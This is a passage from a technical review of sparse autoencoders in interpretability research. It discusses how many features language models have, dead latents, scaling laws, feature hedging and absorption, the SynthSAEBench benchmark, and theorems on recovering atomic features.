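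The total-information measure had identified the planted number of features in Anthropic's synthetic data, but it failed as a guide to quality on the real model. An SAE with hundreds of active latents and a low reconstruction error could need less total information than a sparser SAE, and the total did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed.

Larger dictionaries made finer distinctions, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. The SAE with 512 latents has one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents has three: one responds more to letters within base64 text, another responds more to digits, and the third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents has many more. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different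 contexts.

They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, arranged in clusters of similar directions. A smaller dictionary would give a summary of each cluster. On this view, the "correct number of features" matters less than it first seems, because a coarse dictionary can be useful even if it is incomplete.

If the conjecture is right, there may still be a true count, but there is no longer a reason to expect the loss curve to bend sharply at it. In the toy data, the planted directions were random and well separated, so an SAE either found each one or missed it. If real features come in tight clusters, a single latent can approximate a whole cluster quite well, and each additional latent reduces the loss only modestly, so the loss can fall gradually over a huge range of widths.

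### Why dead latents stopped being evidence

Bricken and colleagues considered dead latents wasted capacity. During training, they periodically reset the encoder weights of latents that had not fired for a long time to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They found that this let an SAE of a given width represent more features.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise describe dead latents as an obstacle to studying how SAEs scale. They added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the live latents' reconstruction error. This gives the dead latents the gradient they otherwise lack and moves them towards representing something the SAE does not yet capture.

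Either method makes Conjecture's first sign unusable, because the sign depended on surplus latents dying and staying dead. A revived surplus latent can become a duplicate, a finer split of an existing feature, or a fit to noise, because it can learn to fit almost any leftover error. The number of dead latents then depends on how strongly the training procedure revives them.

Latents can also die long before an SAE runs out of features, so dead latents are not a reliable sign that it has run out. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from Anthropic. They counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens.

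| Width | Share of dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

Someone looking for the widest SAE with almost no dead latents would have stopped at about a million latents. The larger SAEs had several times as many live latents, including features for concepts that the smallest lacked, such as a group about earthquakes. Even the largest SAE was clearly incomplete, because Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all.

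Later research also looks for the cause of dead latents in training. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead latents in standard L1 SAEs to an instability. *Med-SegLens* (2026) still follows the older interpretation. It compares SAEs for medical images at 8, 16 and 32 times the input dimension, and takes the high share of dead latents in the largest as a sign of too many parameters. That share may be a sensible guide for choosing a practical width, but it doesn't measure how many features the network has.

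### Rare concepts need wider dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues found a more informative pattern when they tested which concepts get their own latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt and identified the five most active latents. The model wrote explanations of these latents, and a human judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept.

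Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent was similar in all four categories. It was slightly less than once in F tokens, where F is the number of live latents in the SAE. For the largest SAE, that means slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for all three SAEs.

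A tentative explanation is Zipf's law, the observation that the nth most common item in a collection often has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If an SAE learns the F most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/F, as observed. By the same rule, an SAE would need roughly a billion live latents to learn a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

This makes it hard to infer the number of features from a size curve. Text contains ever rarer names, places and phrases, so wider SAEs may keep finding new ones, up to the largest size anyone can afford to train. The pattern may also reflect the SAE's training data as much as the model. Those data closely resembled the text on which Anthropic had trained Claude 3 Sonnet, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether frequency in the SAE's data or in the model's data matters.

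A sparse autoencoder can capture information about something without having a separate latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals, together with one for places in New York State, would be enough to identify New York City. Whether New York City is then a feature of its own or a combination of two others depends on the definition of a feature.

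*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives no estimate of the total number of features. It says the number found is quite likely "orders of magnitude short", and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had. This is plausible because the computation needed to train an SAE grows with its width multiplied by the number of training steps. If an SAE must see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, the amount of data must also grow with the width, so the computation grows with the square of the width. Going from 12 million to a billion live latents would then take roughly 7,000 times the computation, assuming the same share of dead latents.

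### Scaling laws without a bend

Scaling laws describe how a loss falls as a model gets more resources. For each computing budget, Templeton and colleagues looked for the best combination of width and training steps. The loss at these settings fell approximately as a power law. Each tenfold increase in computation reduced it by about the same factor, so the curve has no bend that would mark a natural place to stop scaling up. The best width also rose as a power law, somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

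At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the formula that best fits their reconstruction error has a constant term:

error = A × L^(−c) + e

Here L is the width, A and c are positive numbers, and e is an error that remains at any width. The curve flattens as L grows because e makes up more and more of the total error. The flattening therefore doesn't mean that the features have run out, and no width on the curve marks the point where they do. With the made-up values A = 1, c = 0.25 and e = 0.1, the error is 0.20 with 10,000 latents, 0.13 with a million and 0.11 with 100 million. The last hundredfold increase reduces the error by only about 16%, but it shrinks the part that depends on width by the same factor as the hundredfold increase before it.

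*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) applies sparse dictionaries to the weights that turn a model's final vector into scores for each possible next token, instead of to the model's activations. Here too, the fit kept improving as the dictionary got wider on every model tested. Doubling the width also raised the share of rarely used latents.

Such curves also depend on L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low, and that the wrong L0 makes an SAE learn incorrect features. A smooth improvement in loss with width could therefore come partly from latents that don't match the model's own features.

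### Features on curved surfaces

The features discussed so far are single directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider features that need several dimensions. A model might, for example, represent the time of day as a position on a circle. This is one feature in two dimensions, but an SAE can divide the circle into arcs and assign a latent to each. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. With points from hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents.

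Their argument treats SAE training as a problem of dividing up a limited number of latents. Suppose feature i fires with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, and let ℓᵢ(nᵢ) be the average loss that remains when it fires. The SAE minimizes

Σᵢ pᵢ ℓᵢ(nᵢ), where the nᵢ add up to the width L.

For a feature with a single direction and a fixed strength, the first latent removes most of the loss and a second doesn't reduce it further. The best SAE with L latents then gives one to each of the L most common features, so the number of features it finds equals its width. For a feature on a curved surface, even a thousandth latent can still reduce the loss a little. If the feature is common enough, adding that latent may reduce the total loss more than using it for a rare feature would.

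To see when this happens, suppose that the frequency pᵢ of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+a), and that the loss on every feature falls as n^−b, where n is the number of latents on that feature. A large a means that frequencies drop quickly, and a small b means that extra latents keep reducing a feature's loss even when it already has many. When the latents are divided optimally, moving one from any feature to another would not reduce the total loss, so nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+b)).

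If b is larger than a, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width L. If b is smaller than a, it grows only as L^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. As L grows, the share of latents that find a new feature shrinks towards zero.

Even one such feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature lies on a curved surface and all the others are single directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million or so latents on the curved one.

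The problem doesn't show in the total loss, which falls as a power law whether new features take most of the latents (as L^−a) or the curved surfaces do (as L^−b). A smooth scaling curve from a real model could therefore come from an SAE that is steadily finding new features or from one that is tiling features it already has with more latents. In the second case, the curve can keep falling long after the number of latents has passed the number of features.

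It is unclear whether this happens in real SAEs. The calculation assumes that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so it ignores superposition. The values of a and b are also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate a from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, by measuring how quickly firing frequency falls with rank. They found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 and took them to mean that a is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1+a), so these slopes would give a negative value of a, which points to the harmless case. Either way, the estimate assumes that each latent corresponds to one feature, which is the assumption in question.

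The best evidence against the worry comes from Michaud and colleagues' own toy experiments. The circles and hollow spheres had a fixed radius, so the feature always fired with the same strength. When the researchers let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. Real features usually vary in strength, so curved surfaces may absorb far fewer latents in practice.

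If SAEs were tiling curved surfaces finely, many latents should also have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Few latents in Gemma Scope do. Michaud and colleagues examined the latents in one SAE with 262,000 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in each case that neighbour was dead. In an SAE trained on Inception-v1, an image model, a meaningful share of latents did have very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates, and Michaud and colleagues left the question open.

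### No accepted count for any real model

As of late 2026, no estimate of how many features a real language model has is generally accepted. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 12 million live latents, but the model may have fewer features than that, since some latents may be duplicates, fine splits of one feature, or pieces of a curved surface.

A count of features would also need a definition of a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, measures superposition by how many features per dimension a decoder can read back. That number depends on the kind of decoder, the distribution of feature values and the acceptable error. In the survey's simplest example, two features share a single dimension. If both are rare enough, a decoder with a ReLU can recover them almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half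 of each feature's variance unexplained. Under a strict error limit, the count for that dimension is therefore two with the ReLU decoder and zero with a linear one.

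## Dictionaries smaller than the planted set: 16,384 features and 4,096 latents

If a language model always has more features than its SAE has latents, tests at matched width cover a case that never occurs in practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench around narrower SAEs, with 4,096 latents for 16,384 planted features. An SAE this narrow blends features together, largely because doing so lowers the reconstruction loss, although it could in principle learn 4,096 features perfectly and ignore the rest.

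### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

The most common feature fires in about 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%. In between, the rate falls roughly with the square root of the feature's rank, which is slower than Zipf's law usually describes. Training uses 200 million samples, so even the rarest feature should fire about 100,000 times. If an SAE misses a feature, a lack of examples is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

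Most of the features are arranged in 128 hierarchical trees, as "golden retriever" belongs under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". Each tree has three levels below the root, with four children per parent, which makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in total. A child can fire only when its parent does, siblings never fire together, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does. The other 5,504 features are not in any tree.

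The firing of different features is also weakly correlated for reasons unrelated to the trees. For each sample, the generator draws one normally distributed number per feature, and the feature fires if its number passes a threshold set by its firing rate. The numbers are correlated because they share 25 random factors. With the standard settings, the correlation between two of them is typically about 0.05, positive or negative, so the strong dependencies in the data come from the trees.

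On average, 34 features are active per sample. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's documentation, the 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of these. An SAE that learned exactly those 4,096 features would miss about nine active features in an average sample.

### The case for a narrow SAE

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents because, they argue, SAEs for language models are "always narrower" than the true number of features. They cite Templeton and colleagues, whose largest SAE was clearly incomplete.

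But the evidence doesn't support "always", because an SAE can miss concepts and still have more latents than the model has features if enough of its latents are duplicates or fine splits. Testing a narrow SAE is still sensible, since the case is plausible and matched-width tests leave it out.

### Good reconstruction, poor recovery

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each. Besides the one-to-one matching score, they measured how well each latent detects the planted feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is active. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. F1 combines the two into one number and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The results at an L0 of 25 were:

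| Design | F1 | One-to-one score | Distinct features per latent | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Standard L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The fourth column is the number of distinct planted features that are the nearest match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. The last column is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

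The matching pursuit SAE reconstructs the data best, but its latents are the worst detectors. The Matryoshka SAE has the best detectors and the second-worst reconstruction. On a real model, only reconstruction can be measured directly, so someone who chose the SAE with the lowest loss would pick the one with the worst detectors.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more, which made reconstruction harder for every design except matching pursuit. As overlap increased, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its F1 and one-to-one score fell. Its flexible encoder seems to use accidental overlaps between features to rebuild an activation from latents that don't correspond to the active features.

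The ranking of designs in the table can evidently change with the training choices. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark, using settings from their own synthetic test. With 20 active latents, a plain TopK SAE had an MMCS of 0.64, while the Matryoshka SAE came last at 0.31. Their settings and recovery score differ from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

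For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples, on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.97, so a linear method can detect these features from the activations. Probes have an advantage over an SAE because their labels specify which feature to detect, while an SAE also has to discover the features.

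This gap has since closed. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, working mostly on its own, raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 with the same 4,096 latents. One change let the encoder correct its first estimate once, using the error in the first reconstruction. The one-to-one score rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84. The author suspects that some of the gain comes from tuning to this one dataset, and the new encoder seemed to break on language models at the setting that worked best on this dataset.

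Tests designed for real models can miss such differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the benchmark and, for each feature in a set, gave a classifier the 16 most useful latents. The classifier's accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' one-to-one scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### What a small spread between seeds means

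The scores hardly change from seed to seed. At an L0 of 25, the standard deviation of the one-to-one score is between 0.0003 and 0.003, depending on the design. A difference of 0.01 between designs is therefore very unlikely to be luck, which makes the benchmark good for comparing them. Measurements on real models are much noisier. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the best-scoring SAE on several common metrics was different for each of three training seeds.

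We can't tell from the scores whether the five seeds learned the same dictionary. If one SAE learned 4,096 planted features perfectly and another learned 4,096 different ones perfectly, both would have a one-to-one score of 1.0, but their seed overlap would be zero.

This extreme is unlikely, because learning common features reduces the loss more than learning rare ones, whatever the seed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examines whether and when an undersized dictionary recovers the underlying features. Chanin assumes that SAEs with 4,096 latents learn roughly the first 4,096 features.

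Averaging also hides variation between seeds. If each latent's cosine with its planted feature varied independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 4,096 latents would vary by only 0.2/√4,096, or about 0.003. That is as large as the biggest spread in the benchmark. If a gain for one latent tends to come with a loss for another, the average can vary even less.

Even latents that match the same planted feature may not match each other. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.79 with the feature, each is about 38 degrees away from it. The cosine between them is 1 if they deviate in the same direction, about 0.62 if their deviations are unrelated, and only 0.25 if they deviate in opposite directions, which puts them 76 degrees apart.

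So these scores are possible whether the dictionaries agree a lot or only a little. Measuring agreement requires comparing the dictionaries directly, as Choi and colleagues do for every pair of seeds in their tests. None of SynthSAEBench's metrics does this, but the trained SAEs are public, so the comparison would be easy to run.

### Why a narrow SAE blends features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, explain why the latents of a narrow SAE point in the wrong directions. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, the SAE can lower its reconstruction loss by mixing some of the other feature into that latent. They call this feature hedging.

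The smallest example has two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, which fire with strength 1. Feature f₁ fires in 30% of samples. Feature f₂ fires in 10%, and only when f₁ does. The SAE has a single latent with direction w of length one, no bias and no sparsity penalty. Its weights are tied, meaning that the encoder and decoder use the same direction. The latent's activity is then w·x, the reconstruction is (w·x)w, and the squared error is

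‖x − (w·x)w‖² = ‖x‖² − (w·x)²

The first term doesn't depend on w, so the best direction is the one that makes the average of (w·x)² as large as possible. That average equals wᵀMw, where

M = [[0.3, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]]

The diagonal entries of M are the rates at which each feature fires, and the off-diagonal entries are the rate at which both fire together. The direction that maximizes wᵀMw is the top eigenvector of M, about (0.92, 0.38). The latent is therefore a blend of the two features, about 22 degrees away from f₁. A ReLU would not change this, because w·x is never negative here.

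| Sample | Share of samples | Error with w = f₁ | Error with the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ alone | 20% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both features | 10% | 1 | 0.29 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The correct direction gives no error when f₁ fires alone, but misses f₂ completely when both fire. The blend makes a small error in the first case and a much smaller one in the second, which cuts the average loss by about 40%. More data or longer training wouldn't help, because the blend is the true minimum of the loss.

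Chanin and colleagues found the same behaviour in trained SAEs with one latent and a bias. In one test, f₁ fired in 25% of samples and f₂ fired in 5%, again only together with f₁. The f₂ component of the latent was about a quarter as large as the f₁ component, close to the ratio of 0.24 given by the eigenvector calculation for these rates.

They then changed how the features depend on each other:

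- When the features fired independently, the latent learned f₁ cleanly, and the decoder bias absorbed the average contribution of f₂.
- When f₂ was merely more likely to fire alongside f₁, the latent blended them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. Mixing in f₂ makes the latent fire more often, and a strong penalty makes that too expensive.
- When f₂ was less likely to fire alongside f₁, the latent picked up a negative amount of f₂. A stronger penalty didn't help, because a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more.

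With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with the weak penalty. Having too few latents had therefore caused the problem.

In strict hierarchies, by contrast, a sparsity penalty can produce feature absorption when the SAE has enough latents for both parent and child. The parent's latent then stops firing whenever the child's latent fires. For example, a latent for American cities might not fire on New York because New York has its own latent. Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider, while hedging gets worse as it gets narrower, so a recovery curve for hierarchical features can combine both errors and need not peak at the planted count.

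Hedging also limits the score that a narrow SAE can reach on SynthSAEBench. Suppose the latent in the example fired exactly when f₁ does, with the right strength. The decoder direction with the lowest loss would then be the average activation over those samples. Because f₂ is present in a third of them, that average is f₁ + f₂/3, which has a cosine of 0.95 with f₁. In a comment on the post about Claude's research, the author describes a similar check on the full benchmark, in which a decoder of 4,096 directions was trained on the true feature activities. Even with this perfect encoder, the one-to-one score was only about 0.87.

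A score of 0.84 is thus close to the practical limit for this width and loss, and comparing it with 1.0 exaggerates how badly the SAE has done. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard hedging as the problem to solve and want methods that recover features cleanly even in a narrow SAE. That would probably require a different loss, because even with a better encoder, the current loss would still favor blending features in the decoder. The F1 of 0.97 shows that the damage is mainly to the decoder directions, since a latent can fire at nearly the right times while its direction still contains pieces of other features.

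### Hedging in a language model as width grows

Nobody can compare a latent with the true feature in a real model, so Chanin and colleagues looked at what happens when an SAE has more latents. If existing latents contain pieces of features that have no latent of their own, then adding latents for those features should remove the pieces from the existing ones.

They trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on activations from Gemma 2 2B over 250 million tokens. They then added 64 new latents to a copy of each and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. For each original latent, they took the difference between its final directions in the two versions and measured how much of that difference lay in the space spanned by the new latents. They subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions and called the average the hedging degree, which should be about zero without hedging.

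The hedging degree was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell steeply with width but did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. In a separate case study, adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 produced one that responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in such links, as hedging would predict.

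The trend with width is persuasive, but the value to expect without hedging is less certain. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any incidental drift in the old ones may concentrate in those high-variance directions. Random directions don't reproduce this, so a small positive value might not indicate hedging. The wide SAEs may still be hedging slightly, but the measurement doesn't show whether they have fewer latents than the model has features.

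### A fixed L0 distorts a width sweep

Blending also happens when an SAE has enough latents but is limited to using too few at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, where an average of 11 features are active at a time. An SAE with 50 latents recovered the features exactly at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, because mixing lowered the loss. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct.

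The best L0 depends on the width. An SAE with 25 latents can represent at most half of the features, and the 25 most common ones have an L0 of about 7.6. The latents were cleanest near that value, though still imperfect because of hedging. If 25 latents were compared with 50 at a fixed L0, the wider SAE would have too few active latents at 7.6, and the narrower one would have too many at 11. Either way, the recovery curve would partly reflect the choice of L0. At a low L0, recovery might even get worse as the width approached the planted count.

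SynthSAEBench has the same issue on a larger scale, since the appropriate L0 is about 25 for an ideal SAE with 4,096 latents and 34 for one with 16,384. A fair sweep would tune L0 separately at each width. On synthetic data, the recovery scores can guide the tuning. For real models, *Sparse but Wrong* suggests looking for the L0 at which the decoder directions overlap least, since blended latents share components and therefore overlap more. This worked on the toy data at both widths. But on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the overlap stayed low over a wide range of L0 values, so the method is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one.

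The hedging experiment on Gemma used BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 25 at every width. *Sparse but Wrong* puts the best L0 for such SAEs on the same layer nearer 200. Some of the remaining hedging at 65,536 latents could therefore come from the low L0. The effect is probably small, because when Chanin and colleagues varied L0 from about 5 to 200 at a fixed width, it mattered much less than width did.

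### The planted count is a guess

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features to use, or how correlated, hierarchical or overlapping to make them. They chose 16,384 features partly for speed. At that size, one GPU generates about 300,000 samples per second, compared with 7,000 for a million features.

They argue that the benchmark is realistic because its features overlap about as much as they estimate a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. But matching that overlap is compatible with almost any number of features, because overlap grows very slowly with the count. By the formula for random directions, the typical nearest-neighbour cosine in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would be about 0.11 for a million features, 0.13 for a billion and 0.16 for ten trillion.

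The ratio of four features to each latent is equally uncertain, and it directly affects the results. If a real model has a hundred features for every latent, its SAE may hedge far more than the benchmark suggests. If it has fewer features than latents, hedging may be a minor problem and absorption a larger one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the dimension, the correlations, the firing rates, the firing strengths and the depth of the hierarchy, but not the ratio of features to latents. The benchmark therefore measures recovery at only one width, and can't show whether a curve of recovery against width would bend at 16,384.

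Most of their variations left the ranking of the designs unchanged. But when each feature's strength varied widely from one firing to the next, the standard L1 SAE had the highest one-to-one score, up from the lowest in the main test. Nobody knows how much variation in strength would match a real model, either.

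## Which features survive as dictionaries grow from 512 to 131,072

A real model has no planted features to score an SAE against, but researchers can train SAEs of several widths on the same activations and see which latents reappear. Two groups did this and reached nearly opposite views. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no width gives the right list of features. Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg of Cornell University argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) that such a list may well exist and that wider SAEs recover more of it.

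### Stitching SAEs of different widths

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. In an atomic set, no feature breaks down into simpler ones. To test completeness, they used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so researchers can copy a latent from one SAE into another and see how the output changes. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. They added latents one at a time from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent SAE. If the reconstruction error fell, they called the latent novel, because it carried information the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rose, they called it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already represented that information and the sum now counted it twice.

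Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so the latents were sorted by their cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE. Latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Because it depends on the model and its SAEs, it doesn't mark a natural boundary between new features and old ones.

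By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents, or 43%, were novel. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, roughly half the gap between the two SAEs.

Leask and colleagues had to swap the other latents in groups. They linked latents in the two SAEs whenever their cosine similarity was above the threshold, then replaced each linked group in the smaller SAE with its counterparts from the larger one. This almost always lowered L0. By alternating additions and swaps, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. So a wider SAE adds information and also represents some of the narrower one's information differently.

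### Latents that break down into other latents

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent each colour and each shape separately, so a blue square needs two active latents. With nine latents, an SAE can give every coloured shape its own latent, and the blue square needs only one. A sparsity penalty favours the nine compound latents, even though six features describe the data more simply.

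To look for such compounds, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, with 2,304 latents on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from about four of its own latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. In a check on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of a latent's parts to pick the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The breakdown is only approximate, since the meta-SAE accounts for 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

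Leask and colleagues conclude that small SAEs are incomplete and large ones are not atomic, so no width gives a canonical set of features. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical features exist.

A more optimistic reading of their numbers is that although 43% of the latents in the larger SAE were new, the other 57% had a close match in an SAE half the size.

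### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Peng and colleagues assume that the superposition hypothesis holds exactly. Under this assumption, each activation is a sum of at most K of N features, all with positive strengths. The feature directions overlap little enough that two clearly different codes, each with at most K active features, always give clearly different activations. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic.

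Their Theorem 1 compares this dictionary with any other that meets the same overlap condition and also reproduces every activation exactly. It assumes that the data are rich: every set of K features occurs together, in so many different proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces could contain them. Under that assumption:

- No other dictionary can describe all the data with fewer than K active directions per input.
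- A dictionary with N directions and at most K active per input must be the atomic one, up to the order of its entries.
- A dictionary with fewer than N directions must use at least 2K of them on some input.

An analogy with words explains the doubling. Merging "tree" and "sidewalk" into one word would shrink a language's vocabulary but make descriptions longer, because describing a tree on its own would then require a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

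The coloured shapes show that the theorem depends on richness. Nine compound latents can describe every coloured shape with one active latent instead of two, which the theorem seems to forbid, but the description is exact only if blue and square, for example, always appear in the same proportion. If a faint blue can occur with a strong square, and a strong blue with a faint square, no single "blue square" direction can reproduce both. Leask and colleagues' worry is therefore most serious for features whose relative strengths hardly vary.

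Theorem 1 does not rule out exact dictionaries with more than N directions. The extra directions may go unused, so an exact fit would not determine N.

### What an undersized dictionary recovers

Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers the more realistic case of an SAE with L latents, fewer than N, that fits the data only approximately. Let p₁ be the firing rate of the most common feature, p₂ that of the next, and so on. The total firing rate of the features beyond the first L is

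T(L) = p_{L+1} + p_{L+2} + … + p_N

The theorem guarantees that the SAE recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(L)

A feature is recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity with it above a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, and that latent's activity detects the feature with an F1 above the same threshold. The constant C depends on the threshold, the sparsity of the data and other factors, but not on L or N.

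The theorem assumes that exactly K features fire on every input in the data, with strengths that vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. The SAE may also use up to K latents per input, and its loss must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible at its width. For any two features, when one fires, the other must be absent at least some minimum share of the time, because two features that always fire together would be impossible to tell apart.

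The proof starts from the fact that any SAE can keep the L most common features and ignore the rest. This gives a loss of at most K × T(L), so a near-optimal SAE must also have a small loss if the ignored features are rare. If a feature fires much more often than all the ignored ones together, the SAE cannot reconstruct most combinations containing it badly, because its loss would then be too large.

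So the SAE reconstructs many of these combinations well. As the strengths of the K features in one combination vary, the activations fill a K-dimensional region. The hardest part of the proof shows that the SAE can't cover different parts of that region with different latents, because nearby activations must have nearby codes. A single set of K latents therefore spans almost the same space as the K features.

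The last step compares combinations. Suppose "tree" fires with "sidewalk" on one input and with "car" on another. The sets of latents for these inputs share one latent, which must point along "tree". This step works only because, for every other feature, "tree" sometimes occurs without it. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and posted proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

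The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the firing rate of the ith feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the number of features guaranteed grows with dictionary width L as L^(1−1/α). For α = 1.6, doubling the width raises that number by about 30%. For α of 1 or less, the rare features together fire too often for the theorem to give any general guarantee. With eight active features per input, the steps of the proof also give a constant C above 10^180, so the theorem establishes a tendency whose strength must be measured experimentally.

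### Simulations with known features

Peng and colleagues therefore planted 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight active per sample, and trained TopK SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. They varied α from 0.8 to 2.4 and the number of active latents, k, from 1 to 32. A second dataset had 1,024 families, each with a parent feature and two children that could fire only when the parent did.

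The measure for each SAE was the largest n for which it had recovered at least 90% of the n most common features. A feature counted as recovered if its best match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 or, in a separate test, if a latent detected it with an F1 of at least 0.8. The SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. The choice of k mattered, but k didn't have to be exactly eight.

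A latent counted as persistent if it had a one-to-one match in every wider SAE. With α = 1.6 and k = 8, about 94% to 96% of latents persisted when matched by activity, at a correlation of at least 0.8. In the data with families, the range was 92% to 99%. Directions in those data were less stable, and their persistence rose from 61.5% at a width of 128 to 91.8% at 2,048.

One reason why directions can be less stable than activity is that a parent and child have more than one exact description. If the parent has direction d₁ and strength a₁, and the child has direction d₂ and strength a₂, then for any positive λ

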